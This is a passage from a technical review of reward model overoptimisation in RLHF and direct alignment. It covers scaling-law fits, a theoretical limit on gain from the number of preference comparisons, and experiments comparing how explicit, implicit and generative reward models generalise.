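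Gao and colleagues also asked whether two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was larger and the other was trained on more data. They found weak evidence that this was so. If it holds, the loss that generalisation bounds control would be useful for predicting the result of optimisation, at least among reward models of one type trained in the same way.

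A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting new comparisons between rounds. If the constants stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of d, the final gain increases by βd log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated such rounds with a gold reward. The gap between learned and gold rewards shrank with each round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

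### The same pattern without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its policies can also get worse as they move away from the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, a variant that uses a hinge loss, and tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method.

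Instead of a gold reward, the researchers used the share of the policy's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset. This share generally rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With weak constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The experiment is less controlled than one with a gold reward because people labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 judgements.

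Rafailov and colleagues explain part of the problem using a dataset with only two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, every policy that does the same minimises the DPO loss. One such policy gives A and B 0.05% each and puts the remaining 99.9% on a third response, C, which appears in neither comparison. The training loss contains no information about C, so the probability that the trained policy gives C depends on how the network generalises.

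### A limit on gain from the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the formula for data size that the 2022 experiments did not yield. Their September 2026 theory describes an idealised choice among many possible responses. Each response's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each response is independently admissible with probability p. A dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of responses chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt.

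The reference policy picks an admissible response without using the rewards, so its average reward is μ. A second policy may use the comparisons in any way, provided that its expected KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its gain is then at most

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways.

Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is normal with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget of K, the Donsker-Varadhan argument behind Mroueh's bound on the learned reward therefore limits the gain here to σ√(2K).

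M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, whose expected reward remains μ. Let Z be the largest value of reward − μ among the admissible compared responses, or zero if that is larger. Even a policy chosen with exact knowledge of every compared response's reward could therefore gain no more on average than the expected value of Z.

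The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and for a normal reward the mean of exp(t(reward − μ)) is exp(t²σ²/2) for any t > 0. On average, at most 2pM compared responses are admissible, so the mean of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Jensen's inequality gives

E Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Since both limits apply, the gain cannot exceed the smaller one.

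The same limit holds when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, because noisy labels contain no more information than the exact rewards. It also holds for any method of fitting a reward model.

To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses (774 for M = 300,000) and compare every pair once. Exact labels then give the full ranking. The policy draws a random group of up to exp(K) admissible responses from this set and picks the best, which gives a gain of about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when K and p√(2M) are large. For a fixed p and a large M, this is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

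With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. The loss from ranking errors goes to zero as M grows, but the proof controls it very slowly. If the noise scale equals σ, the bound on this loss falls below σ only when M exceeds 10^70. (A weaker guarantee, with a smaller constant, covers realistic datasets.)

The theory implies that engineers should let the KL budget grow roughly as log(pM). With M = 100,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 12.2 nats if p = 1 and 5.3 nats if p = 0.001. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

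The theory also explains a ceiling on the gain but not a decline. In the construction, the learned reward is each response's average gold reward given the comparisons. The expected gain in gold reward therefore equals the expected gain in learned reward, and a larger KL budget cannot lower either. A reward model that overestimates some responses can still produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

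### The experiment with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

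For the evaluation, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 (8.0 nats) and recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of N they tried. They then fitted curves of the form a + b f(M) to these peaks for ten dataset sizes.

They also tried "tilting", which weights each of the 8,192 responses in proportion to the exponential of a multiple of its learned reward. This approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty without training a policy. For the noisy runs, they sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

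The table shows the R² of three of the fits, meaning the share of the variation in peak gain that each curve accounts for.

| Learned reward model | Labels | Optimisation | √(log M) | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
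| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The results clearly favour growth like √(log M) or log M over growth like √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range of M. A straight line relating them at the ten sizes has an R² of 0.998. For the smallest reward model, the difference in fit is not statistically significant with exact or noisy labels, and log M fits slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger models with exact labels, paired tests favour √(log M).

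The experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts, because the smallest dataset contains only 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. It also cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, because each training step used 600 comparisons and the model saw each comparison once. M = 600 therefore means a single step and M = 300,000 means 500. In the earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, repeating the same data hardly helped, which suggests that training time is not the main cause.

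The proof also cannot explain these results if we take its "responses" literally. All the responses in the evaluation are new, and in the theory a policy gains nothing from responses outside the comparisons. Even on the training responses, the theory would limit the gain to 0.56σ at any M, because each response appears in only one pair and the better of two responses is on average 0.56σ above the mean. The learned reward models did better because they generalised from one response to another, which would be impossible if rewards were independent. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of such generalisation. The formula may therefore fit the data well for reasons other than those in the proof.

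The gold rewards were not exactly normal either. On four test prompts, all the distributions were skewed towards low values. This does not contradict the fit, but it is another way the experiment departs from the theory.

### Why error and gain scale differently

The earlier bounds on the generalisation gap shrink like 1/√n, and the peak gain in this experiment grows roughly like √(log M), where n and M both count comparisons. These rates are compatible because the bounds concern error on typical responses, while the peak gain depends on access to exceptional ones.

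Suppose engineers collect n comparisons of the same 100 responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. As n grows, the error in the learned rewards shrinks like 1/√n, and the average gain from choosing the response with the highest learned reward approaches 2.51σ, the average maximum of 100 draws. Greater accuracy cannot raise the gain above this limit, because there is no better response to find. The average maximum is 3.85σ for 10,000 responses and 4.86σ for a million, so even with a perfect reward model, each hundredfold increase in candidates adds a little over one standard deviation.

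The table shows the generalisation gap for linear rewards with B = 5 alongside the limit from Aouad and colleagues for p = 0.01 and an unlimited KL budget. The two columns rest on different assumptions, so only their rates of change are comparable.

| Comparisons | Generalisation gap (nats) | Upper limit on gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 3.90σ |
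| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 4.45σ |

At a fixed N, more data moves the gain towards what best-of-N would achieve with the gold reward itself. If the shortfall shrank like 1/√M and nothing else changed, the peak gain would level off early. That curve would describe the experiment less well than √(log M) does. If the gains followed √(log M) exactly, fitting a − b/√M at the same ten sizes would give an R² of only about 0.89. One plausible reason the peak gain does not level off early is that better reward models also make larger values of N worthwhile.

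The two quantities also weight errors differently. As Higuchi and colleagues point out, evaluating an optimised policy puts exponential weights on high-reward responses, so a reward model can become more accurate on average while improving little on the responses that determine the policy's gain.

A ceiling that depends on log M requires rewards with no pattern. If rewards are linear in normally distributed features, the comparisons also provide information about uncompared responses. The true gain then keeps growing with N for any fixed M, as long as the learned weights point in roughly the right direction. Real reward models probably fall between these extremes.

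### Accuracy on shifted comparisons

Researchers can study generalisation with less compute by training a reward model on one kind of comparison and testing its accuracy on another. Several studies have done this to compare explicit reward models, which add a linear layer to a language model, with implicit ones, which use the log-ratio reward from DPO. Both types minimise the same preference loss.

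Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, using language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in about half of the runs (52%) on new pairs from the training source, and in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

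The difference also affected policy training. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward model to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The resulting policy's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the result depends on the kind of shift. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each type of reward model ordered correctly, across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

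| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

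The implicit models did much worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and as well or better when the subject changed. Knowing only that the distribution has shifted is therefore not enough to predict which reward model will be more accurate.

Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by calculating the effect of one gradient step, assuming that the language model's internal features stay fixed. For an explicit model, a step on one training pair raises the reward of a new response if its features are more similar to those of the preferred response than to those of the rejected one, so the exact words matter only through these features.

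For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens, so a step that raises the reward of one answer can lower the reward of another with the same meaning but different words. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on tokens that never appeared in training. An explicit model can order the same responses correctly if its features are suitable. Im and Li had a positive result for DPO in a similar setting, but their test responses used the same tokens as the training responses.

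In a simple experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four of disagreeing. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were correct only about 2% of the time.

Explicit reward models also have difficulty in newer tests where the best response depends on what a user wants. For each of four responses in different styles, *RMGAP* (2026) includes a prompt written to make that response the best match. On this benchmark, the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly on average, ranging from 65.9% on reasoning to 73.2% on safety.

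### Accurate judges can train worse policies

Higher accuracy on fixed comparisons does not always produce a better policy. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of an implicit reward and the quality of the resulting policy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this with judges that write out a verdict on two stories instead of scoring each one. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge labelled pairs of stories, and judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels. "Thinking" judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave it immediately. The researchers then trained policies with the judges using DPO, drawing new responses from the current policy throughout training.

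The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on the fixed pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with an answer-only judge reached a higher gold rating. Over all eight, its average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. The thinking judges were also trained with a different method, so the experiment does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

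Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy, even within one training run. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well.

The study also shows the risk of relying on a learned gold judge. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels on new pairs of human-written stories. That figure does not measure its agreement with people on stories from an optimised policy. One of the highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. A different language model compared the best policies of both types and preferred those trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

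For questions with known answers, an answer key can replace the learned gold judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check a learned reward on all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during a training run. The reward was the estimated probability that an answer was correct. Its average calibration error, the gap between these probabilities and actual accuracy, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two did not grow during training.

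This is direct evidence that a learned reward can remain accurate while a policy changes, at least over a short run. It is weak evidence about errors that occur once in a million answers, because a run of 25,600 answers would usually contain none.
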